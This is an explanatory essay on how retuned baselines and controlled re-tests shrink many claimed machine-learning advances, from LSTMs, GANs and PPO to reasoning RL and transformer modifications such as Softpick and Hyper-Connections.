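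Every network has hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate or the amount of dropout that researchers choose before training. Researchers who propose a new method usually try many settings for it, but often copy the old method's score from an earlier paper. Suppose two methods are equally good, so that with randomly chosen settings the accuracy of each follows the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of 5 settings scores 2.3 points above the middle of the curve, and the best of 100 scores 5.0 points above it. The method that got 100 tries therefore looks 2.7 points better, a large enough gain to publish on many benchmarks.

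Comparing two methods under identical training settings can still be unfair, because settings that suit one may hold back the other. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) describe accuracy as a function of architecture, training recipe and noise. Ideally, each architecture would be trained with its own best recipe. Nobody can search every recipe, so most of these studies run a similar search for each method instead.

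### Language models, image generators and image search

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared the LSTM, which dates from 1997, with two recurrent designs from 2016: the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design that an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates. They gave the models equal numbers of weights and let an automatic tuner choose the learning rate, several kinds of dropout and a few other settings. Tuning a four-layer LSTM took about 1,500 trials.

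The table gives the perplexity of models with about 24 million weights on Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 60 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 60 equally likely words.

| Architecture | Earlier published result | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 (2014); 69.0 (2016, 28 million weights) | 58.3 |
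| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last to first. Melis and colleagues estimate the noise at about 1 point of perplexity, so its lead over NAS is small but probably real. The LSTM also led on Wikitext-2, a somewhat larger collection, with 65.9 against 69.8 and 75.6 for the other two designs. On a third dataset all three were close. The newer designs gained much less from retuning, most likely because their inventors had already tuned them heavily during development.

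The retuned LSTM combined the 1997 model with recent techniques as well as better settings. It used a 2016 form of dropout, and removing it raised perplexity from 58.3 to 64.5. It also used the same word vectors for input and output, and using separate ones raised perplexity to 63.2. Language modelling had improved, but papers had credited new recurrent cells with gains that the old cell could also achieve.

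*Mogrifier LSTM* (2019), which introduced Melis's next design, used the same kind of tuner to set the hyperparameters of both the new variant and the plain LSTM. Even that did not settle how good the variant was. *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language* (2022) reports that a revised experimental setup lowered the Mogrifier's loss on character-level text by a further 1 to 5%. By then most of the field had moved to the transformer, which had appeared a month before the 2017 study and was not part of it.

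Generative adversarial networks (GANs) went through a similar reassessment. A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that classifies images as real or generated. By 2017 researchers had proposed many variants, often with a new loss function. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) gave seven variants essentially the same architecture and tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each on four datasets. They then retrained the best version of each 50 times with different seeds. They scored the results by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images (lower is better).

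No variant was consistently best, and none consistently beat a version from the original 2014 GAN paper. A generally worse variant with a large tuning budget could outperform a better one with a small budget. Lucic and colleagues concluded that most variants can reach similar scores with enough tuning, but the scores they reported were less uniform. On photographs of faces, a 2017 variant called WGAN-GP scored 30.0 and the 2014 version scored 55.0, a gap far larger than the spread between seeds. On handwritten digits the order flipped, with WGAN-GP scoring 20.3 and the 2014 version 6.8. The results are better evidence that a variant's advantage depended on the data than that the variants were equivalent.

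The team had warned that larger networks and harder images might produce bigger differences. A follow-up, *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018), extended the comparison to regularization, normalization and architectures. *StudioGAN* (2022) later put 30 existing GANs into one code library and found differences among the larger models. StyleGAN2 produced more diverse but lower-quality images than BigGAN, and it was harder to train on datasets whose categories differed greatly.

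The contrast between published and retested gains is starkest in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a search for one photograph of a car model finds others. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that many papers claimed relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. Those papers had often changed more than the training method. One widely cited 2017 method used a ResNet-50 network while its competitors used the older GoogLeNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet-50 found a correct match for 48.7% of bird photographs and GoogLeNet for 41.1%. Most papers also used the test set to choose their settings.

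The contrastive loss baseline was faulty. Its low scores seem to come partly from a 2016 implementation that used only a tiny fraction of the image pairs in each batch. Later papers kept citing those scores instead of rerunning the method.

Musgrave and colleagues compared 14 methods using the same pretrained network, image processing and optimizer. They tuned each method with 50 rounds of automated search, without using the test classes, and averaged the results of ten final runs. The table shows how often the nearest image was a correct match.

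| Dataset | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Online products | 73.1% | 76.2% |

The 2006 method came first on birds and trailed by 3 to 4 points on cars and products. The confidence intervals on those two datasets are narrow enough to make the newer methods' lead credible, so there was some progress, but far less than a doubling. The winners on cars and products, CosFace and ArcFace, came from face recognition, and metric-learning papers had consistently left such methods out of their comparisons. Musgrave and colleagues published their benchmarking code, and a separate team led by Roth examined many of the same flaws at about the same time.

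### Convolutional networks against vision transformers

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The paper reported that ViT matched ResNets with half to a quarter of the compute, and that its performance showed no sign of levelling off. But many papers compared new vision models with ResNets trained using methods little changed since 2015.

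Wightman and colleagues kept the architecture of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and changed only the training recipe, using a newer optimizer, a different loss, and stronger data augmentation that blends pairs of images. Its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.1% to 80.4%. Part of the gain came from longer training, since the best recipe made 600 passes through the data instead of 90. But a shorter recipe, with 100 passes over smaller images, still reached 78.1% with a little over half the computation of the original recipe.

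They then compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size. They tuned a training recipe for each network, using the same number of passes over the data, and also trained each network with the other's recipe.

| | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

When DeiT-S, a transformer, and ResNet-50 were both trained with one of the two recipes, the model that recipe suited scored higher. When each used the recipe that suited it, the transformer led by 0.5 points, compared with 3.7 points in the published figures (79.8% for DeiT-S and 76.1% for ResNet-50). That 0.5-point lead exceeds the noise on this test, where 100 runs of one recipe had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On a second set of test images, though, the transformer was ahead with both recipes.

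Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, also changed the architecture. They started from ResNet-50 and adopted one design choice after another from Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, but did not add attention. They called the result ConvNeXt. Each accuracy is an average of three runs.

| Step, added to those above | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its older recipe | 76.1% |
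| Modern training recipe | 78.8% |
| New division of layers among the network's stages | 79.4% |
| First layer cuts the image into patches | 79.5% |
| Filters that each handle one channel, in wider layers | 80.5% |
| Blocks that are wide in the middle | 80.6% |
| Filters moved to the start of each block | 79.9% |
| 7 × 7 filters instead of 3 × 3 | 80.6% |
| Fewer activation functions, of a smoother kind | 81.3% |
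| Fewer normalization layers | 81.4% |
| Layer normalization instead of batch normalization | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for shrinking the image | 82.0% |

The Swin model of the same size scored 81.3%. Of the 5.9 points ConvNeXt gained, 2.7 came from the training recipe, and no later step added more than 1.0. Liu and colleagues point out that none of the design choices was new, even for convolutional networks. Others had studied each one separately over the previous decade, but nobody had put them together. ConvNeXt is about as clear a case of accumulated refinement as the literature offers, though Liu and colleagues used the transformer as a guide to which refinements to combine.

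The change in accuracy at each step doesn't measure how much that modification is worth by itself, because the team tried the modifications in only one order. For instance, moving the filters lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, but it reduced computation enough to make larger filters practical.

Liu and colleagues called these early results "not yet completely convincing", because vision transformers were expected to pull ahead at larger scales. After initial training on 14 million images, their large model scored 87.5%, against 87.3% for a Swin model of the same size. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained NFNets, convolutional networks from 2021, on about 4 billion labelled images from a Google dataset.

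Their largest network scored 90.3% on ImageNet after about 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. They estimated that, on the same chips, a vision transformer with a published score of 90.2% would need 120,000 core-hours, one with 90.3% would need 130,000, and one with 90.45% would need 280,000. They concluded that compute and data matter most for any sensibly designed model.

The comparison was looser than a retraining study because Smith and colleagues took the transformers' scores from other papers, where the models were trained on a 3-billion-image version of the dataset. NFNets were also designed for the TPU-v4 and do less well on other hardware. Even so, the result weakens the claim that only transformers benefit from very large scale in vision. Smith and colleagues allow that transformers may still be more practical in some settings, for example because similar components can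 handle both images and text.

### How PPO beat TRPO

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the network that chooses actions. An update that changes the policy too much can ruin it, so a method called TRPO (2015) limits how much each update can change it. PPO (2017) was designed to do the same with less computation. It computes the ratio ρ between the new and old probabilities of an action and clips it to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so that pushing the ratio further doesn't improve the training objective. PPO scored higher than TRPO, became very popular, and was later used to train InstructGPT. Its users generally attributed its success to the clipping.

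Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine other changes in PPO's standard code that the paper introducing PPO had barely described or left out. The code rescaled the rewards, normalized the inputs, started from specially chosen weights and sometimes lowered the learning rate during training. Most of these changes can also work with TRPO, so the team tested each update rule with and without them. They also tested PPO without its clipping. The scores are average rewards on three simulated walking and hopping tasks, with at least 80 agents trained for each score.

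| Variant | Code-level changes | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO, core method only | no | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | no | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with additions | yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without clipping | yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On the Hopper task, standard PPO scores 470 points higher than plain TRPO. Adding standard PPO's code-level changes to TRPO recovers 423 of those points, while switching only TRPO's update rule to PPO's gains 99. On Walker2d, the code-level changes recover about half of PPO's lead, and changing only the update rule gains nothing. On Humanoid, TRPO with the code-level changes scores higher than standard PPO.

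That last result should not count as a clear win for TRPO. Engstrom and colleagues took PPO's extra changes from the standard code, but they searched for the best combination for TRPO and gave it one additional change. So the tuning was unequal here too, this time in favor of the older method. Clipping also helped on Walker2d, where PPO scored 425 lower without it and the confidence intervals don't overlap, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarizes the study as showing that PPO does equally well without clipping.

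Later researchers took these details more seriously. According to the same survey, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained 250,000 agents in 2021 and found that the choices that mattered most were normalizing the inputs, setting the starting weights and lowering the learning rate. All three are on Engstrom's list. In 2022, Huang and colleagues catalogued 37 details that anyone reproducing PPO's results on Atari games has to get right. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches that "the implementation is part of the algorithm".

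### Claimed gains in language-model reasoning

After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, many groups reported that a little reinforcement learning made small language models much better at mathematics. These claims needed a different check because the baseline model was already trained. The main risk was that it had been tested under worse conditions than the new model.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, first measured the noise in test scores. A popular test, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. Across the models and tests they examined, scores from repeated runs of the same model had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Running a model on a different computing cluster could change its score by up to 8 points.

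They then retested published models with the same software and hardware, suitable settings for each model, and ten runs on the smallest tests. Their main baseline, a 1.5-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's written solutions, scored 28.7% on AIME 2024. Three models called Open-RS, which had received further reinforcement learning, scored between 28.9% and 31.3%, though their developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%. Only one such model, DeepScaleR, improved robustly. It scored 37.0% on AIME 2024 and 30.3% on the 2025 edition, where the baseline scored 22.3%.

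Reinforcement learning clearly helped models that had not yet learned from worked solutions. One reinforcement learning method raised a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 64.3% to 79.4% on a test of 500 problems, though the developer's own instruction-tuned version reached 82.9%. Training on solutions written by stronger models gave the most dependable gains, but part of the credit for those gains belongs to whoever built the stronger models.

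Other teams found the same weakness in the baselines. A 2025 replication by Chandak and colleagues of seven papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning found that they had significantly underreported their models' starting scores, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), further-trained versions of one 7-billion-weight model beat it by 27 points on average, but most of that lead disappeared once every model got a short round of training on the task before the test. This suggests another explanation for the gains, which is that the extra training had mainly taught familiarity with such tests. Again, gains from learning a stronger model's solutions tended to last.

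An experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) helps to explain this. The researchers picked out 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 tries at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once. So short training seems to make existing abilities more reliable and to teach the expected answer format. Longer training did more. In one run, 2,000 extra steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when the marking ignored format.

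Tuning can also change results so much that new training algorithms are hard to judge. In *LLMZero* (2026), GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored 44.0% with its default settings and 61.5% when an AI agent watched the training and searched for better settings. The result depended heavily on the agent, and with the weakest one tested, the score fell to 39.5%. A ten-point lead over default GRPO would therefore be weak evidence that a rival algorithm is better.

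*JustRL* (2025) suggests that some recent complexity was unnecessary. It trained two 1.5-billion-weight reasoning models in a single stage with fixed settings, where others had used several stages and changing schedules. The models averaged 54.9% and 64.3% on nine mathematics tests, the best results then reported for their size, with half the compute of the more elaborate methods. Adding some standard refinements, such as a penalty for long answers, could make the results worse. The results also show that reinforcement learning can produce real gains on small models if it runs long enough.

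### Methods that need less tuning or scale further

Defenders of new methods can reply that a tie after 1,500 tuning trials is little use to someone who can run only five. For a large language model, a single full-size trial may cost millions of dollars. A method that works well with its first reasonable settings could then be an advance, even if an expert could match it with the old one after more tuning. Lucic and colleagues accept this point and count having fewer hyperparameters as a fair advantage for a GAN.

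But ease of tuning has to be measured too, and newer methods aren't always easier to tune. In the GAN study, good settings for the 2014 version carried over from one dataset to others, while those for WGAN, a 2017 variant, carried over less well. The most informative way to compare methods is to plot each one's best score against the number of settings tried, as Lucic and colleagues did. This shows both how well a method can perform and how many tries it takes to get there.

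The amount of computation a method needs can matter in the same way. TRPO needs demanding calculations for each update, which PPO was designed to avoid. PPO keeps that advantage even though TRPO can achieve similar rewards.

A new method may also pull ahead only at a larger scale. The largest models that Melis and colleagues trained had 46 million weights, so their results are weak evidence of how recurrent networks would compare at billions. Smith and colleagues tested this possibility directly for images and found no sign that convolutional networks fell behind at larger scale. Their result covers only those networks and images, so the case for the transformer in language needs its own experiments at several scales.

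Retuned baselines also benefit from hindsight. The 80.4% ResNet-50 combines a 2015 architecture with 2021 training methods, so nobody could have built it in 2015. The 4.3-point gain is still progress, but retuning shows that the credit belongs to the training recipe rather than the architecture. That change in credit matters more to the question of landmark ideas versus accumulated engineering than how bad retuning makes individual papers look.

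It is harder to say how often such transfers of credit are justified, because researchers tend to retest fields that already look suspicious. The closest thing to a rate comes from outside the usual benchmarks. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* reports that McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined 76 papers claiming that machine learning solved certain physics equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the comparison understated how well the standard methods perform.

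## Experiments that re-test published transformer modifications

Two teams have tested more systematically how often published improvements to the transformer hold up, by comparing each one with the same baseline. Their results bear on the claim that many small refinements drive progress, since a refinement contributes to general progress only if it also works outside the paper that introduced it.

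### Fifty variants in one codebase

By 2021 researchers had proposed many changes to the transformer, but the most widely used models contained few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues considered two explanations in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). The original design might have been close to the best possible, or the changes might help only in the settings where their inventors had tried them.

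The team rebuilt more than 40 modifications in Mesh TensorFlow, a Google codebase. The baseline had 223 million weights and followed the 2017 transformer, except that it normalized values before each layer instead of after it and encoded word order by the distance between tokens. Most variants roughly matched the baseline in number of weights or operations. The team pretrained each model on about 34 billion tokens of web text, then trained it further on three tasks: SuperGLUE (a set of language-understanding tests), news summarization, and trivia questions answered from memory. It also trained every variant from scratch on English–German translation. The hyperparameters stayed fixed throughout, except that a few variants used a different optimizer.

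| Model | Weights (millions) | Training steps per second | Final loss | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 223 | 3.50 | 1.838 | 71.7 |
| SwiGLU, a gated activation | 223 | 3.53 | 1.789 | 76.0 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization | 223 | 3.68 | 1.821 | 75.5 |
| Mixture of softmaxes in the output layer | 232 | 2.24 | 1.821 | 76.8 |
| Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts | 1,100 | 3.18 | 1.758 | 75.4 |
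| Evolved Transformer, found by automated search | 217 | 3.09 | 1.863 | 73.7 |
| Transparent attention | 223 | 3.33 | 1.874 | 54.3 |
| Dynamic convolution instead of self-attention | 257 | 2.65 | 2.047 | 58.3 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 | 0.88 | 2.053 | 70.1 |

A gated activation computes two transformations of its input and multiplies them, so one controls how much of the other passes through. A mixture of experts has many versions of a layer and sends each token through only one or a few of them, which adds weights without adding much arithmetic.

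Most modifications did not help. Of the 51 variants in the main results, 15 finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline, and five of those were versions of the gated activation. Another five beat the baseline by about 0.01 or less. Differences that small could be noise, because each final loss comes from a single run and the baseline's loss had a standard deviation of 0.005 across five shorter runs.

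Narang and colleagues sorted the clear improvements into three groups. Some were minor changes, such as gated activations and RMSNorm. Others needed more weights or time, such as the mixture of softmaxes, which trained more than a third slower. Researchers had developed the rest in Mesh TensorFlow, the codebase used for the tests.

Even the improvements depended on the rest of the model. When the team repeated the experiment with learned position codes, an older way to represent word order, three of the 15 variants did worse than the baseline, and RMSNorm's lead shrank from 0.017 to 0.009.

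The team checked two ways its tests might have been unfair. One was the lack of tuning. The Universal Transformer applies the same layer repeatedly instead of stacking different ones, and it has many settings to adjust. With the standard settings, its loss early in training was 2.40, against 2.18 for the baseline. The team tried 25 configurations, and only two improved on the standard settings, both by cutting the number of repetitions from 16 to 2 and making the model slightly larger. The better one reached 2.265. Tuning closed about three fifths of the gap, but the model's loss was still higher than the baseline's.

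The other possible flaw was faulty code. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review its versions. Six replied, and all confirmed that the code was correct. So no inventor checked the code for most of the modifications.

### Nineteen newer modifications

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) repeated the exercise with later inventions. Their baseline had 1.2 billion weights, more than five times as many as the 2021 baseline, and they compared it with 19 modifications. They trained every model on the same 23 billion tokens with the same recipe, without tuning any of them individually. The main measure was average accuracy on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading, on which the baseline scored 48.3%.

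The team then tried 12 of the modifications in models with 3 billion weights. The table lists most of the results as percentage-point differences from the baseline.

| Modification | What it changes | 1.2 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets low attention weights to zero | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Normalizes before attention but after feed-forward layers | +0.67 | training failed |
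| QK-Norm | Normalizes queries and keys | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalizes before and after every layer | +0.51 | +0.99 |
| ReLU² | Squares the output of ReLU, with no gate | +0.49 | +0.93 |
| Selective Attention | Lets the model mask distracting tokens | +0.45 | +1.07 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | Adds a different gated activation | +0.34 | +1.69 |
| Selective Attention with QK-Norm | Combines the two | +0.23 | +1.18 |
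| LayerScale | Starts each layer's contribution near zero | −0.91 | not tried |
| Hyper-Connections | Runs several residual paths side by side | −2.03 | training failed |
| Attention Residuals | Lets a layer choose among earlier layers' outputs | −6.11 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | Rescales attention scores by text length | −6.21 | training failed |
| Sigmoid attention | Scores each token without softmax | −16.12 | −18.03 |

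### Noise floors and multiple tests

Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline three times with different random seeds to judge which differences were real. The runs scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, a standard deviation of 0.21 points. The researchers considered a modification distinguishable from noise if its score was more than two standard deviations, or about 0.42 points, from the baseline's average. By that rule, six modifications were better than the baseline, seven were indistinguishable from it and six were worse. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread well, but the scores for QK-Norm and Softpick, which also got three runs each, varied even less.

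Testing many modifications at once also makes false positives more likely. A test at the 5% level wrongly flags a useless modification one time in 20. If 19 useless modifications each took such a test independently, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^19, or about 62%. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the 5% among the tests, so each modification has to pass at about the 0.26% level.

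Only two improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, passed the corrected test. HybridNorm then failed at 3 billion weights, where all three training runs, each with a different seed, broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. Normalizing after a layer lets the values inside the network grow with depth, and the larger model had 28 layers instead of 24.

Even Softpick's success is less certain than it looks. Comparing its three runs with the baseline's three gives a p-value of 0.0053, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 190. That would be strong evidence if Softpick were the only modification tested, but it does not meet the corrected threshold of 0.0026.

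But this doesn't show that the other 17 of the 19 modifications are useless. The Bonferroni correction guards against even one false positive, which makes it more likely to miss real gains. If none of the 19 had any effect, we would expect fewer than one to improve by two standard deviations by chance, but six did. A milder correction, which limits the share of false positives among the results counted as significant, keeps five improvements instead of two.

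The experiment also couldn't detect a 1.2x compute multiplier, which Amodei says is the most common kind of refinement. Going from 1.2 to 3 billion weights on the same data took about 2.5 times the compute and raised the baseline's score by 1.6 points. At that rate, a 1.2x gain is worth about 0.3 points, which is below the 0.42-point threshold. This conversion is rough because it relies on one larger run in which only the model's size changed. Still, a modification that was "indistinguishable from the baseline" could have given a gain of up to roughly 1.3x, and several gains of that size would add up to a large improvement.

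The results for the larger models were also more favorable than the paper's title suggests. All seven candidate improvements that finished training at 3 billion weights beat the baseline, by 0.93 to 1.69 points. At 1.2 billion weights, two of them had differed from the baseline by no more than the noise. The ranking of the seven also changed a good deal between the two sizes, and QK-Norm with GeGLU moved from sixth to first.

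However, all seven results depend on the same baseline run, so they are not independent confirmations. Each model was also trained only once. An unlucky baseline would have made every modification look better by the same amount, and six of the seven gains did grow markedly with scale. If noise at 3 billion weights is similar to noise at 1.2 billion, bad luck could explain part of the lead but hardly all of it. Two more baseline runs would have largely settled the question.

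### Models with good loss and poor answers

With sigmoid attention, loss on held-out text was only 2.4% worse than the baseline's by the team's calculation, but average accuracy was 16 points lower, at 32.2% compared with 48.3%. Someone who ranked the modifications by loss would have put it close to the baseline.

Softmax attention divides a fixed total weight among the tokens, whereas sigmoid attention scores each one separately. Zhao and colleagues think this spreads attention too thinly for tasks that depend on finding one particular word. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 42% to nearly zero. They report that scores on the other 11 tests fell by 3 to 8 points each, but all 12 losses together would lower the average by at most 11 points, which leaves part of the 16-point drop unexplained.

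A score of 32% is also close to guessing, which would average about 30% on the 11 of the 12 tests that have a simple guessing rate. It would be odd for a model to predict text almost as well as the baseline yet score barely above chance. A mismatch between training and testing could produce this pattern. The team's sigmoid rule divides by the length of the text, and most test questions are much shorter than the 1,024-token passages used in training. Such a fault would not show up in the loss, because the team measured it on passages of the training length. SSMax's formula also uses text length, and it lost 6 points of accuracy with a loss only 3% worse.

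Similarly, in the 2021 experiments, transparent attention, which feeds the decoder a weighted blend of the encoder's layers, had a loss 2% worse than the baseline's but a SuperGLUE score 17 points lower. Across all the variants, loss still predicted SuperGLUE scores fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.87, and question answering less well, at 0.69. But small differences in the scores are hard to interpret. For example, a variant with a smoother activation called GeLU had the same final loss as the baseline but scored 4 points higher on SuperGLUE.

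### Rankings that change with scale

A modification that improves the transformer at one size may make it worse at another. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared the standard transformer with other architectures at sizes from about 15 million to 40 billion weights. They trained over 100 models with the same software and data, then trained them further on language tasks. Several of the researchers had also worked on the 2021 study, and both studies used the same codebase, so the two are not independent.

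The table gives SuperGLUE scores for four of the architectures. The smallest models have roughly 20 million weights and the largest between 2 and 3 billion.

| Size | Standard transformer | Evolved Transformer | Gated activations | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 | 57.0 | 48.8 |
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 | 67.4 | 51.1 |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 53.4 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 | 74.3 | 52.4 |
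| XL | 81.5 | 78.3 | 82.9 | not given |

The Evolved Transformer performed slightly better than the standard transformer at the two smallest sizes and worse at the other three. Performer, which approximates attention to reduce the computation needed for long texts, was worse at the smallest size, and the gap grew with scale. When Tay and colleagues fitted a line relating computation to pretraining performance for each architecture, the standard transformer had the steepest slope, although it was not the best at every size. The architectures that changed it least, such as the one with gated activations, scaled similarly.

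Some of these reversals may be noise, since the paper gives only one score per model. Gated activations beat the standard transformer at every size except the large one, where they scored 4 points lower despite having a better loss. The comparison was also uneven because the team could not enlarge every architecture in the same way, and it warns readers not to trust the results for its largest Switch Transformer.

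The study also contains gaps between loss and task performance as large as the one for sigmoid attention. The largest MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention in the encoder with fixed patterns for combining tokens, reached the same loss as the large standard transformer but scored 19 points lower on SuperGLUE. Zhao and colleagues overlook such cases when they describe their 16-point gap as several times bigger than anything in this earlier study.

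### Why modifications fail to transfer

Noise can explain small gains that vanish, but not losses of 6 or 16 points, which have other possible explanations.

Many of the modifications that helped in the 2021 tests came from Mesh TensorFlow, so it was natural to suspect that the results depended on the codebase. Inventors who worked in it may have fitted their methods to it, but some were also unusually successful. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of both the original transformer paper and the 2021 study, had proposed SwiGLU and worked on mixtures of experts, and both ideas later spread to models built with other software. In the 2026 tests, improvements such as QK-Norm came from outside groups, so familiarity with the codebase can't explain all the successes.

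Lack of tuning better explains some failures. A shared training recipe favors the baseline because years of use have fitted the recipe to the standard design. LayerScale's inventors chose their other settings to suit it. HybridNorm might not have failed at 3 billion weights with a lower learning rate, and Zhao and colleagues accept that retuning could rescue the models that failed. Narang and colleagues argue that a truly useful modification shouldn't need special settings. That standard is sensible for choosing what to adopt, but less suitable for explaining past progress, because large laboratories tune the designs they use.

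The strongest objection to the 2026 results is that several of the tested modifications differ from their published versions. In the formulas below, x is an attention score and n is the number of tokens.

| Modification | Published version | Re-tested version | Inventors' result | Re-test at 1.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid attention | sigmoid(x − log n) | sigmoid(x + b) / n, with b starting at 0 | +0.1 points at 1 billion weights | −16.1 points |
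| Hyper-Connections | Learned weights for reading, writing and mixing several residual paths | An added running average of earlier outputs | +1.3 points at 1 billion weights | −2.0 points |
| Softpick | ReLU(eˣ − 1), divided by the sum of the absolute values of eˣ − 1 | ReLU(softmax(x) − 1/n) | 2.5 to 6 points worse at 1.8 billion weights | +0.9 points |

Dividing by n changes sigmoid attention drastically. A sigmoid never exceeds 1, so after the division no token in a 1,024-token passage can receive a weight above 1/1,024. In the published version, one token can receive a weight close to 1. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, had already tried the division in a speech-recognition model, where it raised the word error rate from 2.2% to 2.7%. Their own version matched softmax in language models with 1 billion weights.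 On longer texts it fell a point behind until they added a normalization layer. With that layer, it was 0.6 points ahead at 7 billion weights. The 16-point drop is therefore weak evidence about the method they published.

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) designed *Softpick* to remove the extreme values that make models hard to compress, and did not claim better accuracy at full precision. It roughly matched softmax at 340 million weights but did clearly worse at 1.8 billion. The only modification that passed the corrected test and then trained successfully at 3 billion weights is therefore a new variant of a published method, so the result is not a clear example of transfer.

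Simplifying a method for a re-test can remove much of its benefit, and Hyper-Connections are an example. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a single running total, the residual path. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gave the model several such paths, with learned weights for how each layer reads from them, writes to them and mixes them. The Tencent team's code applied the method at a point where it had no access to a layer's input, so their version has no learned reading or mixing. In the original experiments, leaving the reading and mixing weights untrained raised the loss by 0.021, about two thirds of the method's total gain.

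Zhao and colleagues suggest that Hyper-Connections may need a much bigger model to help, and cite one with 671 billion weights. But Zhu and colleagues reported gains from Hyper-Connections in ordinary models with 1 and 7 billion weights and in a 7-billion-weight mixture of experts. Zhu and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as in the re-test, so the length of training may matter.

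Other groups have since confirmed the benefit. *mHC* (2025) tested models with 27 billion weights. Their average score on eight benchmarks rose from 53.1 to 56.7 with the original Hyper-Connections and to 57.6 with a constrained version. Training with the original version was unstable at that size, which fits the breakdown at 3 billion. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used a mixture of experts with 15 billion weights, about 1 billion of them active for any token. The baseline averaged 52.4 on five tests, and seven versions with learned reading and writing scored between 54.7 and 56.2. Learned reading and writing improved scores without any mixing, which again suggests that the missing reading step was a cause of the failed re-test.

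This gain comes with slower training. Zhang and colleagues found that the constrained version adds less than 1% to the arithmetic but 7% to 27% to the training time, because the chips have to move more data. Their simplified design cut the extra time to 2.4% for the largest model they timed.

Attention Residuals are harder to judge. Zhao and colleagues checked their code against the original paper line by line and are confident it is correct. But the formula in *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) starts the learned query at zero and doesn't divide the scores by √d, while the Tencent version starts the query at random values and divides the scores by √d. With vectors of 2,048 numbers, that division makes the scores about 45 times smaller, so the model begins with almost equal weights on all earlier layers and has to learn a much larger query to favor one. Nobody has shown whether this explains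 the 6-point loss, and the method's effect may really depend on scale.

Some tests were also unlikely to show a benefit because they did not include the problem the modification solves. Softmax-Cap, for example, limits extreme attention scores to prevent numerical errors on long texts. The limit almost never took effect on the short texts used here, so it could hardly have changed the result. SSMax is also meant for long texts.

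### What became standard

A few modifications did spread widely. The 2026 baseline already contained SwiGLU and RMSNorm, which had both done well in 2021, and Zhao and colleagues describe this design as the common standard in model families such as Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. Newer ideas therefore had to improve on a baseline that included the best of the older ones. That helps explain why GeGLU, which was among the best modifications in 2021, gained nothing in 2026, when it was compared with the very similar SwiGLU.

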